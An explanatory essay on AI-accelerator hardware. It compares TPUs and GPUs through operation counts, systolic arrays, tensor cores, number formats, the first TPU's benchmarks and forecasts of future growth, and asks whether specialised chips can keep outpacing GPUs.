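# Whether neural-network-specific hardware can keep improving far faster than GPUs

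## How neural-network chips work and how their speed is measured

A neural-network-specific chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor used mainly or only to run or train neural networks. The best-known examples are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google put into its data centres in 2015. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* counts Amazon's Trainium and the wafer-sized processor of the start-up Cerebras among the others that have been deployed in practice. Their main rival is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a programmable parallel chip originally designed for drawing images and now the standard hardware for AI training. Since 2017 Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, has also put circuits for neural-network arithmetic in its data-centre GPUs.

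Neural-network chips may be improving at a faster rate than GPUs, or they may only have made one-time jumps that GPUs made as well. If their rate is faster, the gap widens every year. After a one-time jump, the gap stays the same size until GPU designers borrow the idea, and then it closes. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know something about what the chips compute and the units their makers use to state speed.

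### Counting the operations

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which sit in large matrices. To run one layer of the network, a chip multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a long sequence of such products, with cheap steps in between that treat each number separately. Here is a very small product:

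```
             7   8
1  2  3  ×   9  10   =    58   64
4  5  6     11  12       139  154
```

The top-left entry of the result is 1×7 + 2×9 + 3×11 = 58. A chip computes this sum by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Each repetition is called a multiply-accumulate and counts as two operations. The result has four entries that take three multiply-accumulates each, so the whole product takes 12 multiply-accumulates, or 24 operations. In general, multiplying an N×P matrix by a P×M matrix takes 2NPM operations, a formula given in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. (A strict count here is 20, because the first product in each sum doesn't need to be added to anything, but this difference is usually ignored.) *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to counting operations,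 points out that chip makers also count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Some papers count it as one and so report half as many.

Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well; inference is running the finished network. For each layer, inference computes only the forward product, which takes 2NPM operations. Training computes two more products of the same size. One is used to find how the error would change with each weight, and the other to find how it would change with each input, a result used to adjust the previous layer. Training therefore takes 6NPM operations. Since PM is the number of weights and N is the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), this is about 6 operations per weight per token. Training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations.

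The steps between the matrix products add little to this total, because each takes fewer operations by a factor of roughly the network's width, which is in the thousands. Attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another, is an exception for long texts. By the same textbook's estimate, its operations outnumber the rest once the text is longer than about eight times the network's width, or some 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. But most of attention is also matrix multiplication, so it runs on the same circuits.

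Matrix multiplication also reuses its data heavily. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations on only 34 million input numbers, each used in 4,096 multiply-accumulates. A chip can therefore avoid most memory traffic by fetching each number once and using it many times. The designs below differ mainly in how much they exploit this reuse.

### One multiplication in four designs

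The second step of the sum above multiplies 2 by 9 and adds the result to the running total of 7, which gives 25.

A central processing unit (CPU), an ordinary computer's general-purpose processor, fetches an instruction, decodes it, reads the three numbers from registers (tiny stores beside the arithmetic circuit), computes 25 and writes it back. Very little of the energy goes into the arithmetic. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on Google's TPUs, says that control logic, on-chip memory and register accesses use most of the energy when a CPU multiplies matrices. Stanford CS149's *Mapping AI Applications to the AI Datacenter* (2025), a university lecture, gives rough figures for an older manufacturing process: 0.9 picojoules for a 32-bit arithmetic operation, 5 for a read from on-chip memory and 640 for loading 32 bits from a mobile device's main memory. Loading a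 number from outside the chip therefore takes about 700 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. A CPU also gives much of its area to circuits that predict which instruction comes next or run instructions out of order. These circuits speed up varied programs but do little for a long, predictable run of multiplications.

A GPU divides its area among thousands of cores that are simpler than a CPU's. Each performs one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, and Nvidia's H100 has 16,896 of them for 32-bit numbers, according to TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer*. The cores work in groups that carry out the same instruction on different data, so the chip fetches and decodes each instruction only once per group. But Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that every calculation still has to read its operands from registers or shared memory and store its intermediate result,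 which the next step then has to read back.

In 2017, Nvidia introduced the tensor core, a unit inside the GPU that multiplies small matrices in one instruction. Every clock cycle, the first version could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third. This takes 4×4×4 = 64 multiply-accumulates, while an ordinary GPU core does one per cycle. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how later versions took larger matrices and more number formats. The program doesn't have to store and reload intermediate results within a tensor core's calculation. Tensor cores are less flexible than ordinary cores because they can only multiply and add matrices, so the GPU keeps its ordinary cores, caches and scheduling circuits for everything else.

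The TPU carries the idea much further with a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate cells that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Kung (1982) had already described this design in *Why Systolic Architectures?*, comparing the memory to a heart that pumps data through the cells, each of which uses a number before passing it on. A TPU loads the weights first and keeps them in place. For the small product above, one column of cells holds 7, 9 and 11 from top to bottom, and the next holds 8, 10 and 12. The inputs then enter from the side, each row starting one cycle after the row above it, while the running totals move down.

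| Clock cycle | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×7 = 7 | |
| 2 | 7 + 2×9 = 25; 4×7 = 28 | 1×8 = 8 |
| 3 | 25 + 3×11 = **58**; 28 + 5×9 = 73 | 8 + 2×10 = 28; 4×8 = 32 |
| 4 | 73 + 6×11 = **139** | 28 + 3×12 = **64**; 32 + 5×10 = 82 |
| 5 | | 82 + 6×12 = **154** |

The 25 appears in cycle 2 and moves one cell down without needing its own instruction or going to a register. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in both columns. In an array 256 cells wide, it uses each input in 256 columns, and Jouppi estimates that this cuts the energy overhead per calculation by a factor of more than ten.

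The first TPU had a 256×256 array, or 65,536 cells, running at 700 million cycles per second. At two operations per cell per cycle, that comes to 92 trillion operations per second. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google made room for the array by leaving out caches, branch prediction, out-of-order execution, multithreading and several other features that CPUs or GPUs use to raise average speed. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip. The paper also reports that the TPU ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than CPUs and GPUs of its day.

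A large array also takes time to fill and drain. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) gives the time for a batch of B inputs on an N×N array as 2N + B cycles. With N = 256, a batch of 256 takes 768 cycles, while an always-busy array would need only 256. A batch of 4,096 takes 4,608 cycles, so the array runs at 89% of its full rate. Current TPUs hide most of this delay by loading the next weights and inputs while the current ones are still moving through. Some cells are still idle if the matrices are narrower than the array.

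Tensor cores are similar to this design. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) treats both circuits as systolic and finds that the main difference is that neither matrix stays in place in Nvidia's version, so the unit cannot hold one set of weights while a stream of inputs passes through. An H100 also has many small matrix units, while a TPU has a few very large ones. But tensor cores supplied 98% of a data-centre GPU's speed in 2024, up from none in 2016, according to the Stanford lecture's chart. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of matrix-multiplication cores attached to fast memory, a description that also fits a TPU.

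### Units, number formats and real speed

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number of them a chip does per second. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. TOPS means trillions of operations per second of any kind, and usually refers to operations on 8-bit whole numbers. The same chip can have different speeds for different number formats. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, lists the TPU v5p at 459 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 918 TOPS for 8-bit ones.

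A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits set the scale, and the mantissa bits hold the digits. The number 6.5, for instance, is 1.625 × 2². Its mantissa needs three bits, so an 8-bit format with three mantissa bits can store it exactly, while the 4-bit format must round it to 6. These are the usual layouts:

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
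|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| FP8, finer version | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP8, wider version | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| INT8 | whole numbers from −128 to 127 | – | – | 127 |

Precision, the number of bits per value, affects speed because narrower numbers need smaller circuits. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one, according to Jouppi, Young and colleagues. Using 8-bit values also halves the bytes to move. The BF16 format came from Google's software, which already saved space by keeping only the top 16 bits of each FP32 number. Jouppi recalls that FP16 had too small a range for this. A chip that multiplied BF16 inputs and added up the products in FP32 gave the same results as the existing software, with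 a smaller multiplier.

Chipmakers can also advertise higher speeds by assuming structured sparsity. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Skipping half the multiplications lets Nvidia advertise twice the speed. Its data sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 teraFLOP/s in BF16, with a footnote about sparsity, and How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* advises halving that figure. Without zeros in the required pattern, the chip's limit is about 990 teraFLOP/s.

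Even 990 is a peak figure, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the clock speed and the operations each unit does per cycle. Achieved performance is the speed on a real task. According to the same chapter, H100s usually reach 80–85% of their claimed peak, and TPUs closer to 95%. Whole training runs reach a smaller share because chips also wait for memory and for one another. A table in the Stanford lecture lists GPU training runs that achieved between 41% and 49% of peak, for models with 1.7 billion to a trillion weights on 32 to 3,072 GPUs.

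That share is called utilisation. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation of Google's open-source training software, defines it as the rate at which the hardware completes the operations the model needs, divided by the hardware's peak rate. If a training step needs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and the chip's peak is 10¹⁵ per second, the ideal time is 5 seconds, so a measured time of 12.5 seconds means a utilisation of 40%. The definition leaves out work that the model does not strictly need, such as recomputing values to save memory, so extra arithmetic does not raise the figure. The result still depends on how the needed operations are counted. Each token in a language model attends only to earlier tokens, which halves the attention work, but MaxText used to count the full amount. With very long texts, that choice alone can change the reported figure by almost a factor of two.

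Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory, often determines how close the chip gets to its peak speed. An H100 can do about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it must perform roughly 295 operations on each byte it loads to reach its peak. When B tokens pass through a weight matrix together, each weight takes up two bytes and is used in 2B operations, which makes B operations per byte. The chip therefore needs to process about 300 tokens at a time. Training processes thousands at once, and so does the first stage of inference, in which a language model reads the user's prompt. The model then generates its answer one token at a time and must read all its weights for each token. For a single user that is one operation per byte, and the H100 would run at about 0.3% of its peak. Companies recover much of the lost speed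 by serving many users together. A specialised chip's faster arithmetic therefore helps much more in training than in generating text for a few users, unless its memory is also faster.

Training is also harder for a chip to support than inference. It has almost always used floating-point numbers, while 8-bit integers are usually good enough for inference. The first TPU could only do inference.

Price-performance is the number of operations per second per dollar. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an illustrative price of $30,000 gives 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or 13 billion at 40% utilisation. TPUs often have no purchase price, since Google rents them out. In such cases, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated prices from cloud rental prices, assuming that the cloud company kept a 40% margin. Cost comparisons between TPUs and GPUs depend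 a good deal on such guesses.

### A higher level and a higher growth rate

Suppose GPUs double in speed every two years. One rival chip starts out ten times faster than a GPU, because it omits unneeded circuits and uses numbers with fewer bits, and then also doubles in speed every two years. Another starts at the same speed as a GPU but doubles every year.

| Year | GPU | Tenfold jump, then ordinary growth | No jump, steady faster growth |
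|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 16 |
| 6 | 8 | 80 | 64 |
| 8 | 16 | 160 | 256 |
| 10 | 32 | 320 | 1,024 |

The chip with the one-time jump is ten times as fast as the GPU in year 0 and still ten times as fast in year 10. The jump equals 6.6 years of ordinary growth, and the chip with the faster growth rate overtakes it after 6.6 years. If GPU designers copy the improvement in year 4, the GPU's speed rises from 4 to 40 and the lead disappears, though neither chip's underlying growth rate changes.

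The two patterns are easy to confuse over a short period. Two years before the jump, the jumping chip's predecessor had a speed of 0.5, and two years after it the chip had a speed of 20. That fortyfold gain in four years looks like a doubling every nine months, but extending that trend would give badly wrong predictions within a few years. Studies of real chips also differ in how they count such jumps. Epoch AI followed each number format separately and treated the move from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores as an additional gain of about ten times. Del Sozzo and colleagues put tensor-core speeds into the same series as earlier speeds, and found a doubling time of only 1.43 years for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in FP16.

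Jumps can add up to a growth rate if they keep happening. In the example, doubling every year amounts to ordinary growth plus an extra factor of ten every 6.6 years. For specialised chips to hold that pace for twenty years, their designers would have to find three of these tenfold gains, and GPU designers would have to fail to copy any of them.

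## The case that specialised chips will outpace GPUs

In the late 2010s, several leading computer architects expected chips for neural networks to improve much faster than other processors. At its strongest, their case has four premises:

1. Transistors improve more slowly than they used to, so a newer manufacturing process no longer makes every chip much faster.
2. Processors that can run any program spend most of their energy on work other than arithmetic.
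3. Neural networks need only a few kinds of operation, so a chip for them can leave out most of the circuits behind that overhead.
4. Designers who give up generality can keep finding large savings for many years.

Removing overhead and supporting only a short list of operations should give a one-time gain in performance, because a designer can remove a circuit only once. If overhead takes a fraction f of a chip's energy, removing all of it multiplies the operations per joule by 1/(1 − f), which is five if overhead takes 80% and ten if it takes 90%.

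A slowdown in transistor improvement doesn't by itself favour either side, since TPUs and GPUs depend on the same manufacturing technology. Suppose better transistors multiply the speed of both by t each year, while better design multiplies a TPU's speed by 1.5 and a GPU's by 1.25. The TPU's lead then grows by a factor of 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 a year, whatever t is. A lower t only means that design accounts for a larger share of the progress. Specialised chips will therefore improve faster than GPUs only if their designers keep improving their designs faster than GPU designers do.

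### The argument for domain-specific chips

Hennessy and Patterson (2019) made the general argument for specialised chips in their Turing Award lecture, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*. They start with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, which he revised in 1975 to every two years. By 2018, chips had only about one-fifteenth as many transistors per area as the revised prediction implied.

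The end of Dennard scaling mattered as much. For decades, smaller transistors also used less power, so a square millimetre of chip drew about the same power however many transistors it held. This relationship began to weaken noticeably in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012. Chips now have to slow down or switch off idle parts to avoid overheating, so energy per operation is the main constraint on speed.

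CPU designers were also running out of ways to turn extra transistors into speed. A modern CPU core may have 60 instructions in progress at once. About 15 of them are branches, points where the program can continue in one of two ways, and the core guesses which way each will go. To waste no more than 10% of its work, it must guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, since 0.993¹⁵ is about 0.90. Few ordinary programs are that predictable. On a set of test programs, an Intel Core i7 threw away 19% of the instructions it executed. The speedup from adding cores is also limited. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* points out that if an eighth of a task must run in sequence, even 100 extra processors cannot make it more than eight times faster. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that CPU performance grew 52% a year in its best period but only about 3% a year most recently.

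Their remedy is the domain-specific architecture, a programmable chip tailored to one class of problems. Such a chip can control many arithmetic units with a single instruction and use numbers with fewer bits. Its software can set in advance which data stays on the chip, which removes the need for caches that often use about half of a processor's energy. Programmers can write for it in a specialised language such as TensorFlow, whose explicit matrix operations are easier for a compiler to fit to the hardware.

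Neural networks suit specialised hardware unusually well. *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2012) said that specialisation could make a chip 100 times more energy-efficient than a general-purpose one, but that nobody knew how to do this cheaply for a broad range of applications. A chip that serves only one small market may never repay its design cost. Neural networks turned out to be useful for speech, vision, translation and search ranking, so one narrow design could serve many large markets.

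This argument is weaker against GPUs than it looks, though, because Hennessy and Patterson count GPUs among the domain-specific chips, and most of the waste they document occurs in CPUs. A GPU already controls many arithmetic units with one instruction. Hennessy and Patterson also declined to predict whether GPUs, TPUs or some other design would win. Nvidia used the same reasoning to sell GPUs. In FedScoop's *The Era of AI Computing*, the company contrasts CPU gains of 10% a year with its new Volta GPU, which had 15 times the peak speed of a design launched two years before.

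### What the first TPU achieved

The best evidence for a large gain over GPUs came from Google. In 2013 its engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data-centre capacity. They set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and had it running in data centres 15 months later. Google kept buying GPUs for training.

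Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, measured the chip on six applications that represented 95% of its use in July 2016. Two were multi-layer perceptrons, which alternate matrix products with simple steps. Two were LSTMs, which process a sequence such as a sentence one step at a time. The other two were convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, including one from the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The models had between 5 million and 100 million weights, far fewer than today's language models have.

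The engineers compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google had in its data centres. Like the TPU, the K80 was a 28-nanometre chip. Each K80 card carries two chips, and the speed figures below are for one of them.

| Application | Share of TPU use | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron A | 61% for both | 41.0 | 16.7 |
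| Perceptron B | | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM A | 29% for both | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM B | | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional A | 5% for both | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional B | | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Mean, weighted by use | | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The well-known claim that the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster comes from two weighted means, which put it at about 15 times faster than the K80 GPU and about 30 times faster than the CPU. Results for single applications varied much more, from no gain over the K80 to a 60-fold gain.

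The claim of 30 to 80 times better energy efficiency likewise combines two comparisons. Per watt, TPU servers delivered 29 times the performance of K80 servers and 83 times that of CPU servers. These figures exclude the power used by the host CPU that every TPU or GPU server needs. Including it reduces the advantages to 16 and 34 times. Google used power as a stand-in for cost because it could not publish the prices it paid. Jouppi has since said that the first TPU improved performance per dollar of total cost, including electricity, more than tenfold.

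Three features of the test helped the TPU. One was a strict limit on response time, which for the first perceptron meant that 99% of requests had to finish within 7 milliseconds. A K80 could meet this limit only by processing 16 requests at a time, at 13,461 requests per second. With batches of 64 it reached 36,465 per second, but the slowest 1% then took 8.3 milliseconds or more. The TPU processed 225,000 per second within the limit and 280,000 without it, so it was 16.7 times as fast as the K80 with the limit and 7.7 times as fast without it. Google's products did require this limit, but training has no equivalent, so a GPU loses less of its speed there.

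The number format helped as well. The TPU used 8-bit integers, which the K80 did not support, so the GPU ran the same models with 32-bit floating-point numbers. An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory traffic of a 32-bit one. Since memory bandwidth limited the TPU on both perceptrons and both LSTMs, 32-bit weights would have cut its speed on them to roughly a quarter. The CPU could use 8-bit integers, but Google's engineers had adapted only one application to do so, and it ran about 3.5 times faster. If the other five had gained as much, Jouppi and colleagues calculate, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. (The lower end of each range is an unweighted mean.)

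Google also ran the K80 without Boost mode, which raises the card's clock speed, because its servers could not have powered and cooled as many cards with Boost on. This mattered less, because on the second LSTM Boost multiplied the K80's speed by 1.4 but also its power use by 1.3.

Even with these allowances, the TPU's lead was exceptional. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* contrasts it with the previous decade of research on general-purpose processors, in which papers typically claimed improvements of 10% or less, based on simulations. It attributes the lead over the K80 to the large systolic array, the 8-bit integers, the omitted features and the use of a single processor, which makes response times easier to predict. Google could make each of these choices only once, so the result is strong evidence that specialised chips can reach a higher level of performance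 but little evidence that they will keep improving faster than GPUs.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered in a blog post within days. He agreed with Google that practical AI needs accelerator chips, as HEXUS reported, but objected to the choice of the K80. Nvidia by then sold the P40, a 16-nanometre GPU that could do 8-bit arithmetic. De Maesschalck (2017), in *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims*, noted that the TPU was still almost twice as fast.

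That comparison uses peak speeds:

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Rated power (watts) | Peak speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80, one chip, 32-bit | 2.8 | 150 | 0.019 |
| P40, 8-bit | 47 | 250 | 0.19 |
| First TPU, 8-bit | 92 | 75 | 1.23 |

The TPU had 33 times the K80's peak speed and 66 times its peak speed per watt. Compared with the P40, it had twice the peak speed and 6.5 times the peak speed per watt.

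The P40 may even have been faster than the TPU on real inference. Tech Monitor reported Nvidia's claim of a 26-fold gain in deep-learning inference for the P40, probably measured against the K80. The TPU was 15.3 times as fast as the K80. If the K80 was Nvidia's baseline, and Google's applications would have gained as much, the P40 would have been about 1.7 times as fast as the TPU. This is possible despite the TPU's higher peak because the TPU averaged only 23% of its peak on Google's applications.

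Google's engineers replied that the P40 did not exist when they deployed the TPU in early 2015, and that cloud companies took 5 to 25 months to offer a new Nvidia GPU after its announcement. The P40 also did not check its internal memory for errors, so Google could not use it in its data centres and never ran the six applications on it. The engineers also argued that a newer GPU should be compared with a newer TPU. They estimated that giving the original TPU the K80's type of memory would have tripled its speed while using 10 more watts.

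Google's claim about the chips it could buy in 2015 still holds. The TPU also kept a large lead in energy efficiency, at least at peak, where it was 6.5 times ahead of the P40 despite being made on an older process. Its lead in speed did not last. Between the K80 and the P40, Nvidia raised peak speed 17-fold by adding 8-bit arithmetic, moving to a newer manufacturing process and allowing more power. The newer process and higher power would have helped a new TPU too, but 8-bit arithmetic was one of the TPU's own advantages, and Nvidia matched it within about two years.

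### Whether the gains can continue

In the abstract for one of his conference talks (O'Reilly, 2018), Patterson predicted that chips and supercomputers designed for machine learning will "improve even faster than Moore's original 1965 prediction". Moore's original rate was a doubling every year, or about a thousandfold in a decade. Since Patterson's prediction includes supercomputers, some of that growth could come from connecting more chips, without making each chip faster or cheaper.

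One-off design improvements have added up to sustained growth before. *21st Century Computer Architecture* cites an estimate that better design, separately from better transistors, made processors about 80 times faster between 1985 and 2012, or 18% a year for 27 years. But the supply of ideas dwindled. Running more instructions at once was the main source of CPU design gains from 1986 until about 2002, when processors began to waste too much work on wrong guesses about which instructions would come next. Specialised chips may be at the start of a similar run, but nobody could have known in 2018 how long it would last.

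The first TPU left room for improvement. Jouppi and colleagues modelled several changes to it. Quadrupling its memory bandwidth would have made it about three times faster on average. Quadrupling its clock speed would have made the convolutional networks run about twice as fast but hardly helped the other applications. Enlarging the matrix unit from 256×256 to 512×512 would have made the chip slightly slower. For instance, one of the LSTMs used a 600×600 matrix, which the existing unit could cover in nine steps, taking 18 microseconds. The larger unit would need four steps, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

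These results count against the idea that specialisation itself keeps producing gains. More of the TPU's distinctive circuit would not have helped on these applications, and the upgrade that would have helped most was a kind of memory that GPUs already had. Much larger models can fill a larger array, so the limit was not permanent. But when memory is the bottleneck, TPUs and GPUs both depend on improvements in the same memory technology.

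Later TPUs improved quickly, though much of the reported gain came from building bigger machines. Jouppi credits the TPU v3 system with ten times the performance of the v2 system, but it had four times as many chips, so the gain per chip was a factor of 2.5. Each v3 core also had a second matrix unit.

The best reason to expect continuing gains is probably cooperation between the people who design the models, the software and the chips. Hennessy and Patterson argue that large improvements now need a team that understands all three, since a change in one can make another more efficient. A company like Google, which designs all three, can change a model to suit its next chip. This could produce new efficiency gains for as long as models keep changing. GPUs could benefit in the same way, because their largest buyers are AI companies, which have good reason to fit their models to the hardware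 they own.

### The 2018 forecast about start-ups

Many people outside chip design learned of the case for specialised hardware from OpenAI's 2018 *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, more than a tenfold increase each year. One reason it gave that this might continue was that many start-ups were developing AI chips, and some of these companies claimed they would substantially increase FLOP/s per watt within one or two years. OpenAI added that FLOP/s per watt is correlated with FLOP/s per dollar, since electricity and cooling are part of the cost of computing.

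OpenAI's statement was cautious, and later accounts made it stronger. In *Specialized Hardware for AI*, Araki and Lorica write that OpenAI speculated that the start-ups would drive the trend and that their hardware would bring significant gains per watt and per dollar. OpenAI had only passed on what some of the companies were promising. It gave no figure for the improvement and attributed most of the past growth to researchers using more chips in parallel and spending more money. It also expected physics to limit chip efficiency eventually.

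A substantial increase over one or two years would be a one-time jump unless the start-ups repeated it with each new generation of chips.

### The super-exponential forecast

A more ambitious argument relies on the long-run trend in computing price-performance rather than on any particular chip. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that plots calculations per second per $1,000 since 1900. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but on Kurzweil's chart the doubling time gets shorter. By the post's estimate, it had reached 0.93 years by 2023.

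Studies of GPUs find slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, for example, cites an estimate that GPU speed doubled every 2.4 years between 2006 and 2017. The post explains the difference by saying that each class of computing hardware follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. A study of GPUs alone covers only one of these curves. Over longer periods, another class of hardware takes over before the old one has levelled off for long, and the overall trend continues.

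The post's author expects price-performance to rise about tenfold by 2030 if growth is exponential and about a thousandfold if it is super-exponential. A thousandfold gain in seven years requires an average doubling time of 0.7 years. Even if the doubling time stayed at 0.93 years, the gain would be only about 180-fold, so the larger forecast depends on growth continuing to accelerate. The author fitted the curve by eye and calls the figures rough.

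Unlike most of the case for specialised chips, this argument is for a higher growth rate, and it has some statistical support. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tests six historical series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. It rejects a constant growth rate for all six and finds the data compatible with doubling times that keep shrinking. It also questions whether such trends are sustainable.

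Recent data, however, suggest that price-performance is improving more slowly than it used to. In a comment on the LessWrong post, a former chip designer counted how long successive hundredfold improvements had taken: six years from 1997, nine from 2003 and eleven from 2012. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, so the doubling time grew from about 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. The last period ends with the AMD graphics card that is also the newest point on the post's chart. That chart covers 123 years and many orders of magnitude, so a slowdown over two decades is easy to miss.

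The author's main defence was that price-performance can rise without faster chips if higher volumes and better manufacturing make chips cheaper. Another commenter cited reports that profit made up 80–90% of the price of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Cutting a price by 90% would raise price-performance tenfold, but no company could repeat that the next year. Such a cut by Nvidia would also make GPUs more competitive with TPUs.

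The link to TPUs is the weakest part. It appears only in the comments, where the author wrote that TPUs were already rising above the GPU trend. This claim relied on an estimated price for the TPU v5e, and when another commenter objected, the author agreed that Nvidia's H100 offered more 8-bit operations per dollar. Even with better price data, TPUs would differ from the earlier transitions on Kurzweil's chart, which replaced the physical device that does the computing, from relays to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. TPUs and GPUs are both integrated circuits built from the same kind of silicon transistor. If the GPU's curve is flattening because transistors are approaching their limits, the TPU's curve will flatten too. The historical pattern would be a better guide to hardware that replaces the silicon transistor.

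## The case that GPUs have already taken the gains from specialisation

Specialised chips save energy by removing overhead, but the neural-network circuits that Nvidia has put into its data-centre GPUs since 2017 have already removed much of it. This leaves specialised chips less to gain. A more general argument is that specialisation raises a chip's performance only once. After that, most of the improvement comes from better transistors, which GPU makers can buy from the same factories as everyone else.

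### How much overhead a tensor core leaves

In *Deep Learning Hardware*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2022) compares the energy that four GPU instructions use for arithmetic with the energy needed to fetch and decode each instruction and fetch the numbers it works on. He puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (pJ) per instruction.

| Instruction | What it computes | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Largest possible gain from removing overhead |
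|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | one 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 2,000% | 21 times |
| HDP4A | four 16-bit multiply-adds | 6 | 500% | 6 times |
| HMMA | a 16-bit matrix product, on a tensor core | 110 | 27% | 1.27 times |
| IMMA | an 8-bit matrix product, on a tensor core | 160 | 19% | 1.19 times |

The last column is total energy divided by arithmetic energy. For the simple multiply-add that is 31.5/1.5 = 21, and for the 16-bit matrix instruction it is 140/110 = 1.27. (Dally's slides give the overhead of the two matrix instructions as 22% and 16%. Those figures are roughly its share of the total energy, while his figures for the simple instructions compare it with the arithmetic alone.)

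The overhead per instruction is the same in every row, but a matrix instruction spreads it over much more arithmetic. A single multiply-add takes 31.5 pJ. The first tensor core did 64 at once using 140 pJ, or 2.2 pJ each, which is 14 times less. Specialised chips were expected to provide this kind of saving, and Nvidia achieved it while keeping the GPU programmable. A rival chip with no overhead would use only 21% less energy than the tensor core.

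CPUs waste far more energy than GPUs. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives 250 pJ for one instruction on an out-of-order ARM processor, while a 16-bit addition takes 0.032 pJ. Nearly all the energy is overhead, so a specialised chip can be thousands of times more efficient than a CPU on simple operations and still have little room to improve on a tensor core.

The limit of 1.27 is probably too low, though. Dally uses the same 30 pJ for every instruction, but a matrix instruction reads many more numbers than a single multiply-add does. The first tensor core took in two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and could add a third matrix of 32-bit numbers, which together fill 32 words of 32 bits. Reading a word from a small on-chip memory takes 5 pJ, so reading all the inputs from one would take 160 pJ, and a chip that avoided these reads entirely could gain a factor of about 2.5. A systolic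 array avoids many of them by holding the weights in place. Registers may take less energy to read than such a memory, so the true limit could lie anywhere between 1.27 and about 2.5.

The table also covers only energy. A GPU's caches, schedulers and ordinary cores take up area, and a chip without them has room for more arithmetic units, provided it has the power to run them. The figures are estimates for a 45-nanometre process, which is several generations older than the processes Nvidia has used for tensor cores. They show roughly how the overhead shrank but can't be used to rank two modern chips that differ by 20 or 30%.

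### How GPUs absorb new designs

Dally expects GPUs to go on copying whatever succeeds elsewhere. "What works in an accelerator will ultimately become part of the GPU," one of Dally's slides reads, and the same slide calls the GPU a platform for domain-specific hardware. Nvidia's record fits this well:

| Year | GPU | New features for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 | 16-bit arithmetic, dot-product instructions |
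| 2017 | V100 | tensor cores |
| 2018 | Quadro RTX 8000 | tensor cores for 8-bit integers |
| 2020 | A100 | BF16, structured sparsity |
| 2022 | H100 | FP8 |

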